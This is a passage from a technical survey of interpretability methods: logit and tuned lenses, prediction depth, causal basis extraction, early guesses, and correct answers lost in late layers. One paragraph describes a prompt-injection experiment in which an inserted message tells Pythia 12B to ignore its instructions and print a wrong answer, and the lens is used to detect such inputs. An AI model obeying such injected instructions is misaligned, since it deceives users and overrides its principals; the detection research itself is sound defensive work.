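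Balogh compared the two lenses at each layer of the smallest GPT-2, a model on which the logit lens already works fairly well. The test used 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured how often each lens's top token was the one that came next. Balogh numbers the layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last of the twelve.

| State decoded | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
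| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

At layer 11, both lenses have the model's own accuracy, 39.0 percent, because no later layers remain to be replaced. At layer 6, the tuned lens reaches about half of that and the logit lens just over a quarter. Between layers 6 and 9, the logit lens gains 18.7 percentage points and the tuned lens 15.9. In this model, mismatched directions cause the logit lens to miss some of the early predictions, but they do not explain why accuracy rises so much in the second half of the layers.

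Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Jump to Conclusions*. They used linear regression to fit a matrix, with no constant term, that maps the hidden state at one layer to the state at a later one. The regression minimises the squared distance between the mapped state and the real one. It does not use token probabilities, and it needs much less computation than the tuned lens. They fitted each map on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences.

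In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token decoded from the mapped state matched the model's final prediction 28 to 45 percent of the time and was among the model's ten most probable tokens 62 to 82 percent of the time. Up to layer 44, the map raised the rate of matching the final prediction by more than 20 percentage points. The improvement therefore does not depend on training the decoder to predict tokens, although these maps are still trained to approximate the final state.

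The difference was even larger in BERT. One test sentence read "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", with the next word hidden. Direct decoding of the state after layer 4 of 24 gave "fellowship", "employment" and "agreement", while the mapped state gave "time", "it" and "her", which at least fit the grammar. After layer 12, direct decoding gave "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the mapped state gave the years 2006 through 2010. The model's final predictions were months. Across 50 sentences and all depths, Yom Din and colleagues judged that 85.4 percent of the mapped top-five tokens fit the context, compared with 52.8 percent of those decoded directly.

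Better decoding let the model skip only a few layers. Yom Din and colleagues tested an early-exit rule that stops when the top token is far enough ahead of the second. The rule skipped 13.8 percent of the layers with their maps and 5.9 percent without, at 95 percent agreement with the full 24-layer GPT-2. This fits the earlier finding that many of GPT-2's predictions settle near the end.

The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, compared the two lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions. It found no sign that the tuned lens changed its results much, though it trained the lens only once per model. Training a lens also works on models that process protein sequences, for which *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) trains a linear map for each layer.

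### Depth as a measure of difficulty

If layers refine a prediction, easy predictions should settle earlier than hard ones. Belrose and colleagues tested this with prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. This is similar to the depth of a saturation event, except that it is measured with the tuned lens. They measured difficulty independently by the point in training after which the model's answer to a question stopped changing. Pythia 12B suits this comparison because its developers released 143 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at even intervals during training.

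Answers that settled late in training also tended to settle in later layers. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all eleven multiple-choice tasks with reported results, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight of the eleven and negative on two. On one of those two, a test of whether two questions have the same meaning, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens.

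Both measures record when an answer becomes stable, whether or not it is correct. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, the model answered 21.4 percent correctly, which is worse than guessing, but the correlation was still 0.50. The result therefore supports a link between stability in training and stability across layers, but it does not show that the model uses the extra layers to work out the right answer.

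Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to change its behaviour. They added a message telling Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer, then recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed across the layers. Using these probabilities, a detector trained only on normal inputs identified the altered inputs perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a detector that used only the hidden state in the middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine. The tuned lens also let them repeat, on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, an earlier experiment with deliberately wrong examples in the prompt.

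### Directions that matter to the lens and the model

Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction to test whether the tuned lens relies on patterns that affect the model's output. The method finds the directions that most affect the lens's predictions, so that researchers can erase them from the model too and see whether its output changes.

The influence of a direction v on a function f, such as the tuned lens, is

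influence(v) = average of KL(f(h), f(h without v))

To remove v, the method replaces the state's component along v with that component's average over the dataset. Setting it to zero would be a worse test, because the output could change a great deal even though no information was lost. For example, a component that is always close to 50 carries no information about the particular input, but zero may be unlike any value the later layers have received.

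The method first searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Because each search can miss the best direction, Belrose and colleagues sort the directions they find by influence. They then erase each direction from the model's own hidden states, run the remaining layers and measure how much the final prediction changes.

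At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens correlated strongly with its influence on the model (rank correlation 0.89). No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model, which is evidence that the lens does not rely on irrelevant patterns at that layer. However, every direction had some effect on the model, including those that barely affected the lens.

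The test does not show that later layers use these directions. The residual stream carries any change at layer 18 directly to the last hidden state, so the output could respond even if no later layer used the change. Directions along which the states vary widely may also affect the output of almost any decoder, which would raise the correlation.

Influence measures how much a prediction changes but not which tokens become more or less likely. If erasing a direction makes "dog" more likely under the tuned lens and "cat" more likely in the model, the direction can still have equal influence on both. Belrose and colleagues therefore measured stimulus-response alignment. The stimulus is the change in the tuned lens's log-probabilities after an intervention, and the response is the change in the model's. The alignment is the cosine similarity between them, after removing any shift common to all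 tokens and weighting each token by its probability in the model's original prediction. It is 1 if the same tokens gain and lose in the same proportions, and around zero if the changes are unrelated.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" describes an intervention on Pythia 160M that replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions at a layer with those from a different text. Because these values occur naturally, the altered state should remain fairly normal. The change in the decoded prediction aligned more closely with the change in the model's output in later layers, and at every layer the alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. In early layers, a change in the decoded prediction is therefore a less reliable guide to how the model's output will change.

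### Work that the translator may do itself

A trained decoder may compute a prediction itself rather than find it in the model's internal states. Researchers have long debated the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained on those states. Barez and colleagues describe three ways a probe can mislead. It can use a feature that merely correlates with the property of interest, recover information that later layers never use, or, if it is complex enough, fit noise. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

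Fitting noise is the least likely of these problems for the tuned lens, because its translators are affine maps and Belrose and colleagues evaluated them on 16.4 million held-out tokens. The causal tests address whether the translators rely on irrelevant features. But a translator can also use the right information to complete a step that the model takes only in later layers.

Balogh's results for the embedding show that this happens. Before any layer has run, the embedding contains only the current token and its position, yet the tuned lens predicts the next word correctly 3.5 percent of the time, five times as often as the logit lens. The translator must have learned which words tend to follow which, a step the model had not yet taken. At later layers, we cannot tell from accuracy alone how much of the prediction comes from the translator and how much from the model.

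Belrose and colleagues' choice of target removes the incentive for a translator to make better predictions than the model's final layer, but it still rewards the translator at every depth for matching that layer's predictions. Suppose the second layer in the toy network with the quarter turn always undoes the turn and adds (1, −1). A translator could learn both steps and give "dog" a probability of 0.71 before the second layer had run.

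The affine form is a better safeguard, but only a partial one. A translator works on one position at a time, so it cannot copy a word such as "plasma" from earlier in the text, as an attention head can. It also cannot carry out a computation that requires several nonlinear steps. But it can learn simple associations, and these may be much of what some later layers contribute. The version for GPT-Neo is less restricted because it includes the model's last layer, which has both attention and a feed-forward layer.

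Even the causal tests cannot show whether the model has already formed the prediction that the tuned lens reads from a hidden state. Suppose a hidden state represents "France" and "capital" but not yet "Paris", and both the translator and the later layers turn the first two into the third. Erasing "France" would then lower the probability of "Paris" in both the tuned lens's output and the model's. The tuned lens would pass both tests even though the model had not yet formed the answer. The tuned lens estimates the best prediction that an affine map can make from the hidden state, which may be better than any prediction the model has made by then.

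Translation can also make meaningless vectors look more coherent. In Pythia 125M, Belrose and colleagues decoded the feed-forward value vectors and scored how similar in meaning each vector's top tokens were. The logit lens gave average scores of 0.080 for the real vectors and 0.069 for vectors from a randomly shuffled matrix. The tuned lens gave 0.163 and 0.153, so both scores roughly doubled but the gap between them did not grow. By their own figures, the tuned lens widened this gap for only five of the eight kinds of vector they tested, although they report that it did so consistently.

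They also ran a removal test, which Geva and colleagues' toxicity experiment lacked. They used each lens to find the value vectors that most favour toxic words, then set those vectors' coefficients to zero. In OPT-125M, removing the 20 most toxic vectors reduced the share of toxic text from 50 to 39 percent when they chose the vectors with the tuned lens, and to 43 percent with the logit lens. In four other models, including the 24-layer GPT-2, toxicity did not fall by more than 2 percent. Most of these models evidently do not depend on a few readable vectors to produce toxic text.

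*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a decoder that corrects for differences between layers by averaging how small changes in a hidden state affect the final hidden state. The decoder is not fitted to the model's final output.

A more accurate lens can be a worse guide to where an intervention will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds vectors to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B to change its answers, and uses both lenses to choose the layer. On geography questions, the tuned lens raised the readability score at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70. But the logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of the five types of question, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. On analogies, the tuned lens picked a layer three away from the best one, and steering there had only 8 percent of the effect it had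 at the best layer. The paper's explanation is that the logit lens measures exactly what steering uses, because the residual stream carries the added vector to the unembedding matrix without a translator correcting it.

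## How early guesses change into the final token

The tuned lens produces readable predictions at depths where the logit lens often gives nonsense, so it can show which token leads in the first few layers and whether later layers replace it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied it to four open models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In the first layers the leading token was usually a very common one, such as "the", and later layers usually replaced it. They call this pattern "guess-then-refine". These early guesses may come from the lens rather than the model, because training a lens to match the model's final output also pushes the lens towards common tokens.

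### Frequency buckets and flip rates

Gupta and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia and sorted each model's vocabulary into four buckets by frequency. The share of the vocabulary in each bucket varies slightly between models because each model splits text into tokens differently.

| Bucket | Number of tokens | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 to 10 | 10 | 23–25% |
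| Ranks 11 to 100 | 90 | 16–20% |
| Ranks 101 to 1,000 | 900 | 16–21% |
| All other tokens | tens of thousands | 35–40% |

They then gave the models Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at random points and recorded which frequency bucket the top token fell into at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top tokens were among the ten most common, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. In Llama3-8B, the share was about 57 percent after the first layer and 30 percent at the end. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up only about 10 percent of early top guesses and roughly four times that share of final ones.

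The flip rate is the percentage of top tokens at a given layer that differ from the model's final prediction, calculated separately for each frequency bucket. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, it was almost 80 percent for the ten most common tokens and close to 100 percent for tokens outside the top 100, and it fell with depth. Gupta and colleagues estimate that 60 to 80 percent of early top guesses eventually change to another token. Like the agreement rates in Geva and colleagues' 2020 study, the flip rate compares each layer only with the final layer, so it misses any changes in between.

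Gupta and colleagues explain this pattern by the lack of information in the first layers. Attention has had little chance to bring in context, and the feed-forward layers that hold most factual associations come later. The best strategy, they argue, is therefore to guess a common token, which the model learns to do during pre-training. But pre-training scores only the final prediction, so it doesn't reward the state after layer 1 for decoding to a sensible guess. Training the tuned lens does reward this, because it lowers the KL divergence from the final prediction at every layer.

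### What a lens would output with no information

Suppose a decoder receives no usable information about the text and has to output the same distribution q at every position. Its training minimises the average KL divergence between the model's final predictions and q. Only one part of that average depends on q:

−Σ p̄(w) log q(w)

Here p̄(w) is the average probability that the model's final predictions give to token w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The expression is smallest when q equals p̄, so the best uninformed decoder outputs the model's average prediction, which very common tokens dominate.

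In the toy vocabulary, suppose the final prediction is 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "the" after one text, and 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "the" after another. The average is 0.3 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.4 for "the". A decoder with no information about the text would output this average, so it would rank "the" first both times. The final layer would replace "the" both times, a flip rate of 100 percent, even if "the" was never the model's top candidate at any layer. A decoder that lacks information can produce both main findings, the surplus of common tokens in early layers and their high flip rate.

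An uninformed decoder cannot produce the exact figures for Pythia-6.9B, though. It has the same top token at every position, so all its guesses would fall into one bucket, not three-quarters of them. A guess would survive only when that token was also the final prediction, so for a fifth of such guesses to survive, the token would have to make up a fifth of all final predictions. The ten most common tokens together make up only a third, and "the", the most frequent final prediction, accounts for 4 to 5 percent of ordinary text.

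The state after the first layer must therefore contain information the lens can use to predict the next token, but this may be little more than the identity of the current token. After "of", for example, "the" is a good guess whatever the rest of the text contains, and Balogh's results for the smallest GPT-2 showed that a translator can learn such associations from the embedding alone.

### Whether the probe ablations answer the objection

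Gupta and colleagues tested in two ways whether the tuned lens creates the bias. They first compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in Pythia-6.9B's final predictions. The two matched closely at the intermediate layers they plotted, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. They conclude that the tuned lens does not put extra probability on common tokens. This doesn't answer the objection, because the uninformed decoder, which outputs the average of the final predictions, would pass the same test perfectly.

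For the other test, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much in training as a token from the third bucket. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in Pythia-6.9B's early layers, far ahead of the tokens actually in that bucket. This makes it unlikely that the lens predicts "the" so often merely because the token is so common in its training data.

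However, a translator could learn to raise "the" from commas, full stops and other common tokens, even if "the" itself barely counted in training. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) fitted the unembedding matrices of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models to the logarithms of the token counts, without running the models on any text. They found that a single direction in each matrix approximately encodes the frequency of every token. Moving a hidden state along this direction raises the logits of common tokens together, so a shift learned from the others would also raise "the". Harder tests would have been to reduce the weight of the whole bucket, or to compare against a lens that has only the constant b and so can only add the same shift to every state.

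Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias in the training method would affect every layer, because every translator is trained with the same loss, yet common tokens dominate only in the early layers. But the objection concerns what a translator does when it has little information. Such a bias would also weaken in later layers, because their states contain more of the information the translator needs.

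Decoding the same early states with the logit lens gives the opposite result. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominate the top guesses, and the ten most common are a minority. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure in early layers and to the size of the last bucket, which holds so many tokens that a meaningless state's top token would usually fall there. That explanation is reasonable, but the preference for common tokens still appears only after translation, and the constant in each translator could be its source.

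A real fallback inside the model is plausible all the same, since models do fall back on common tokens in their final output. Liu and colleagues split the last state into a part along the frequency direction and a remainder at right angles to it. The final probability of a token is then roughly proportional to

(frequency of the token)^λ × (a factor that depends on the context)

The exponent λ measures how strongly the prediction relies on raw frequency. Frequency has no influence through this direction at λ = 0 and full influence at λ = 1. Averaged over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when the tokens were in random order and jumped back up where the text switched abruptly from one article to another.

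Liu and colleagues also changed what Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote by multiplying λ by 0.65. The model then made 14.3 percent fewer errors on a set of school mathematics problems, whereas changes of the same size in a random direction only made it worse. In one problem about sharing cookies among friends, the unmodified model wrote a comma next and left the host out of its count. With the smaller λ, the word "invited" ranked above the comma, and the model reached the right answer.

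These measurements all concern the last state. They show that a model with little information favours common tokens at the output, but not that it does so after its first layer. The ablations by Gupta and colleagues do not show this either, so the objection to the claim that early layers propose common tokens still stands. Their data do support the weaker claim that an affine map can recover little of the final choice from the first layers.

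### Function words, content words and facts

Gupta and colleagues sorted final predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 text openings for each category, and recorded the first layer at which the final token reached a given rank under the lens. Determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Adpositions such as "of" and punctuation also reached it early. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached rank 1 near layer 20 of 32.

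Much of this difference would appear if the lens defaulted to common tokens. If it ranks "the" first by default, then every text whose final prediction is "the" counts as having reached that prediction at the first layer. The measure also records only when a token first reaches rank 1. The token can lose that rank in later layers, so reaching it early is weaker evidence than a saturation event, which requires the token to stay at rank 1. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that frequency could explain the result and use factual questions to separate frequency from difficulty.

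The questions come from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts with answers of varying length, such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", whose answer is "New York City". Gupta and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. Single-token answers first reached rank 1 at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer first reached rank 1 at about layer 25 in both. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached rank 1 at layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

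Few names of places and people are among the most common tokens, so a default towards common tokens cannot explain this pattern. A simpler explanation is that the later tokens are easier to predict. When the model predicts "City", its input already includes "New York", and those two words alone make "City" likely. The translator may also supply part of that association. The comparison also mixes different facts, because the three averages for Pythia-6.9B come from 409, 846 and 924 prompts.

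Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer takes more depth than a single-token answer because the model has to anticipate the tokens that follow. Their results on wrong answers are evidence against this. They used Gemini 2.5, another language model, to pick out incorrect completions that still stated a fact and to mark where the fact ended. Second tokens of two-token answers again appeared at earlier layers than first tokens in all four models, but long wrong answers no longer needed more depth than short ones. If anticipation caused the delay, wrong answers of the same length should show it too. Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that a model recalls an incorrect answer with less effort, but they have not tested this.

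### Valid options before the answer

The remaining case study used tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test with answers A to D, and a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative". Each prompt contained four solved examples. Under the tuned lens, the valid answers reached the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and their order kept changing in the second half. Gupta and colleagues describe this as collecting the options and then reasoning between them.

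The first phase is hard to explain as a fallback. A lens trained on general text should not rank "positive" near the top by default, so the hidden state must reflect the task. For the second phase, the evidence is too weak to justify the word "reasoning". The plots show each option's average rank over many questions. In Pythia-6.9B, the averages lean towards A in the middle layers and towards C and D later, and on the sentiment task "positive" led until the last layer. Such averages can reveal a model's biases, but not whether it weighs the options on any one question. Finding the harder work in the later layers is also a little surprising, since *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models contribute much less than those in the first.

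Gupta and colleagues looked for the two phases without relying on the lens. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another, as Lincroft and colleagues did with "Tower". They copied a state from a run on a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. If they insert the state at an early layer, the later layers can still use attention to read the multiple-choice prompt and collect its letters. If they insert it after the collecting phase, the later layers only have to choose between options that the state already contains, so the model should answer "positive" or "negative" even though the prompt asks for a letter. The model's own output shows which happens, so the test needs no decoder.

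A change from letters to sentiment words must occur at some layer, because a state copied into the last layer determines the output completely, so the informative result is the depth of the change. Gupta and colleagues used the lens to define a transition layer, the first layer at which all the top tokens are valid options (the top four for MMLU and the top two for sentiment). In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this layer was a good predictor of where the patching results changed, so two methods with different weaknesses place the end of the first phase at about the same depth.

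In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the transition too late. The model's top candidates included tokens that were close to the permitted answers but not among them, such as a lowercase letter or the word "neutral". In one sentiment example, "neutral" was still in the top two a few layers from the end. The collecting phase seems to exist in this model, but a definition that requires every top token to be a permitted answer doesn't detect it.

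In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used patching and the plain logit lens and found a sharper change in other models. Their simplest task states a fact and asks for it back, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with four lettered options. They reordered the options to change the correct letter, then copied the state at the last position from one version of the prompt into the other. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the state at layers before 24 did not change the predicted letter, but copying it at layer 24 did. No later layer reversed the effect. Under the logit lens, however, the letter gained most of its score at layers 26 and 29. The information that determines the answer was therefore in the state a few layers before the unembedding matrix could decode it clearly.

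This supports a separation between collecting candidates and choosing among them, but in Olmo the choice happens mainly at one layer rather than over the whole second half. Wiegreffe and colleagues also labelled the options with unusual letters, such as Q, Z, R and X. Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the letters in the prompt only at a late layer, so the early candidates can be the usual answers to such questions even when the prompt does not allow them. Because the logit lens has no trained parts, these early scores are better evidence of a real early guess than the common tokens in Pythia's first layer.

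The model may choose its answer before the last position in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear classifiers on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to identify the winning option at several points in multiple-choice prompts. The classifiers could already identify it in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer". When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters but left the option texts in place, the classifiers at the line break still identified the position of the right text but not its new letter. The letter could be identified in late layers at the end of the prompt.

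On this account, a model first picks an answer by its content and later attaches a letter to it. The apparent choice between A, B, C and D at the last position may be the second step. The evidence for the early choice is mostly correlational, though. Classifiers can identify the chosen answer at the line break, but patching the directions they used had almost no effect there on which letter the model produced. Patching had a strong effect only at the opening bracket before the answer.

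### Steady improvement and early answers

The word "gradual" can mean that the decoded distribution gets steadily closer to the final one, or that the model has an answer early and becomes more confident in it. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist wrote of a representation "smoothly refined into the final prediction", which suggests the first meaning but is easy to read as the second. The flip rates are evidence against the second meaning even if the objection about the lens is right, because either the model's early top tokens mostly differ from its final one, or it doesn't yet have a top token that the lens can detect.

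A prediction can improve steadily even if its top token changes often. In the toy model, the KL divergence from the final prediction falls with every layer, while the top token changes from "the" to "dog". Moving probability from a common token to the right one improves the distribution at every step, but the right token overtakes the common one only once, possibly in a very late layer.

Steady improvement also doesn't show that the layers are revising a prediction. An image classifier may detect edges in its early layers, then simple shapes, then whole faces. A separate decoder trained at each depth would name the object more accurately as the features became more useful, even if no layer before the last represented a guess at the answer. The tuned lens also has a separate translator for every layer, so its rising accuracy is equally consistent with more useful features and with a prediction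 being refined. The collected answer options are better evidence for refinement because they are specific candidates, and the patching results suggest that the later layers choose among them.

The difference matters for early exit, where a later change in the top token means the model has output the wrong one. For Pythia-6.9B, the bucket shares and flip rates imply that stopping after the first layer would reproduce the full model's top token only about 15 to 20 percent of the time, and that the ten most common tokens would appear more than twice as often as they should. No practical method stops that early, but Gupta et al. warn that any exit made while the prediction is still changing risks the same kinds of error. Yom Din et al. and Geva et al. achieved modest savings, which is consistent with this warning.

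Training can improve early predictions. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with LayerSkip, a version fine-tuned to predict the next token from early layers too. Trained linear readers predicted the next token more accurately from every intermediate layer of LayerSkip than from the same layer of the original, by up to 22 percentage points, but the original was at least as accurate at the last layer. An ordinary model's early predictions are therefore weak partly because its training rewards only the final prediction.

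## Correct answers that appear in middle layers and are lost by the end

Stopping a model before its last layer usually lowers accuracy, but with some prompts it raises it. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models prompts that contained wrongly labelled examples. Decoding the middle layers gave the correct answer more often than decoding the last layer, an effect the researchers call overthinking. In such cases the final output is wrong, so the intermediate prediction can get closer to it at every layer and still lose the correct answer.

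### Prompts with wrong labels

A few-shot prompt shows a model several solved examples before the question it has to answer. Halawi and colleagues built such prompts from 14 text classification datasets (on tasks such as sentiment and topic) and a toy dataset in which the model sorts words into vegetables, sports and animals. In the wrong version of a prompt, they swapped the labels consistently, for example by labeling every vegetable "sport". They tested 11 models with up to 40 examples per prompt.

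GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 examples with wrong labels than after 40 with correct labels. With random labels, the drop was 15 points. The model's errors after wrong labels followed the pattern of those labels. On tasks with more than two classes, it chose the label swapped in for the correct one about twice as often after 40 wrongly labeled examples as after none.

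These figures are calibrated accuracies, which correct for a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the input. On a task with two labels, an answer counts as correct if the right label's probability is above its median over the dataset. For example, if the median probability of "negative" is 0.2, a model that gives "negative" a probability of 0.3 on a negative review is counted as correct, even if it gives "positive" 0.7.

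Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer. Accuracy rose in much the same way through the early layers whether the prompt's labels were right or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged within a few layers, which they call the critical layers. After that, accuracy tended to rise with right labels and fall with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the gap between them reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The divergence came around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B.

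With wrong labels, GPT-J's prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than its final output on all but one dataset. The effect depends on the wording of the prompt. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers with 10 of 15 prompt formats. Without calibration, predictions from GPT-J's early layers were sometimes no more accurate than chance, but most datasets still showed the effect.

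### Attention heads that copy the wrong label

Decoding after layer 16 is equivalent to removing every later layer. To find out which parts of those layers lower accuracy, Halawi and colleagues also set only the late attention heads or only the late feed-forward layers to zero, and ran the rest of the model as usual. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. "Late" means after layer 30 in GPT2-XL, layer 16 in GPT-J and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX-20B.

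| Model and labels | Full model | No late attention | No late feed-forward | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, wrong | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL, right | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J, wrong | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J, right | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX, wrong | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, right | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing late attention improves accuracy under wrong labels as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late feed-forward layers has little effect. The gain of 10 points closes a little over a third of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong labels and prompts with right ones. That gap is already 16 points at layer 16, so more than half the loss in accuracy has occurred by then. In GPT-NeoX, none of the removals changes accuracy under wrong labels by as much as one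 standard error, although decoding after layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 datasets.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for attention heads that copy labels from similar examples. When the question is "beet", such a head attends to the labels that followed other vegetables, which may all be "sport" in a prompt with wrong labels. A head's score is its attention to the labels of examples in the question's class, minus its attention to the labels of the other classes, averaged over those classes. With three classes, a head that puts half its attention on same-class labels and a fifth on the labels of the other two classes scores 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. The scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

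Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1 percent of its heads, reduced the accuracy gap by an average of 38.9 percent across the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with wrong labels and sometimes widened the gap. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using only the toy dataset, so the improvement on the other datasets does not come from choosing heads to suit each one. When only half the examples had wrong labels, the reduction was 15 percent.

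The output of these heads also fits the explanation. Decoded separately on the toy dataset, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

The logit lens works poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the decoding experiment on them with the tuned lens. One task was SICK, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and answers "True", "False" or "Not sure". With wrong labels, accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer of BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, then fell by roughly 7 to 12 points to chance (about 0.33) at the last layer. A tuned-lens translator could also produce part of the early answer itself by turning cues about the two sentences into a label. The replication extends the pattern to other models,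 but it is weaker evidence than removing heads from GPT-J.

### Letter counts that the model encodes but does not report

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of correct answers on a task without misleading examples. Twelve open models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA families completed prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The base models, which have had no instruction training, scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

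Datta and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the count of a given letter from the hidden states and tested them on words that were not used to train them. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80 percent at most layers in all the models, and the correct count was readable even when the model then answered incorrectly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 percent. So some of the information is lost between these two positions, before any late layer could suppress it at the second.

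Datta and colleagues next applied the logit lens at two places in each layer, before attention and before the feed-forward layer, to separate the effects of the two steps. At each place they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the model's eventual answer, and averaged the difference over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the difference grew by about 4 points in the second-to-last feed-forward layer, 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in the last feed-forward layer. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward layer. They conclude that these components suppress the correct answer.

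However, the difference can grow even if no layer suppresses the correct answer. Suppose the correct count is "2" and the model answers "1". Before the last layer, "1" has a probability of 0.02 and "2" has 0.01, with most of the probability on other words. After the last layer, "1" has 0.50 and "2" has 0.30. The difference between them has grown from 0.01 to 0.20, even though the correct count has become 30 times as probable and its odds against "1" have improved. Since the model answers every selected prompt wrongly, the difference must be positive at the end, and it will tend to grow in whichever layers shift probability from other words to numbers.

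The reported averages are compatible with this. Datta and colleagues also write that Qwen's last layer raised the probability of its usual answer by about 30 percent. If that means 30 percentage points on the same prompts, and the gap between the usual answer and the correct count grew by 17 points, then the probability of the correct count rose by about 13 points in that layer.

For the intervention, they paired prompts with different answers, such as counting the a's in "apple" and counting the a's in "ada". They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how far the second run's output moved towards the first run's correct count. No attention head with an interpretable pattern carried the count to the end of the prompt. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the result 10 to 15 percent in the wrong direction, which is consistent with it suppressing the correct count.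 But they kept only pairs in which the first run already favoured the correct count, so the test excludes the failures it was meant to explain. They also weighted each score by its own size, which lets a few large effects dominate the average.

Late suppression remains a hypothesis because Datta and colleagues did not test whether the models would count correctly with the late feed-forward layers disabled. Their classifiers give good evidence for the more limited claim that the models encode letter counts that do not appear in their answers. The larger models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned versions behaved in much the same way.

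### Overridden answers and unused candidates

When a correct answer appears in the middle layers but is lost by the end, later layers may have overridden an answer the model had computed, or the decoder may have surfaced a candidate the model never used. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish these cases.

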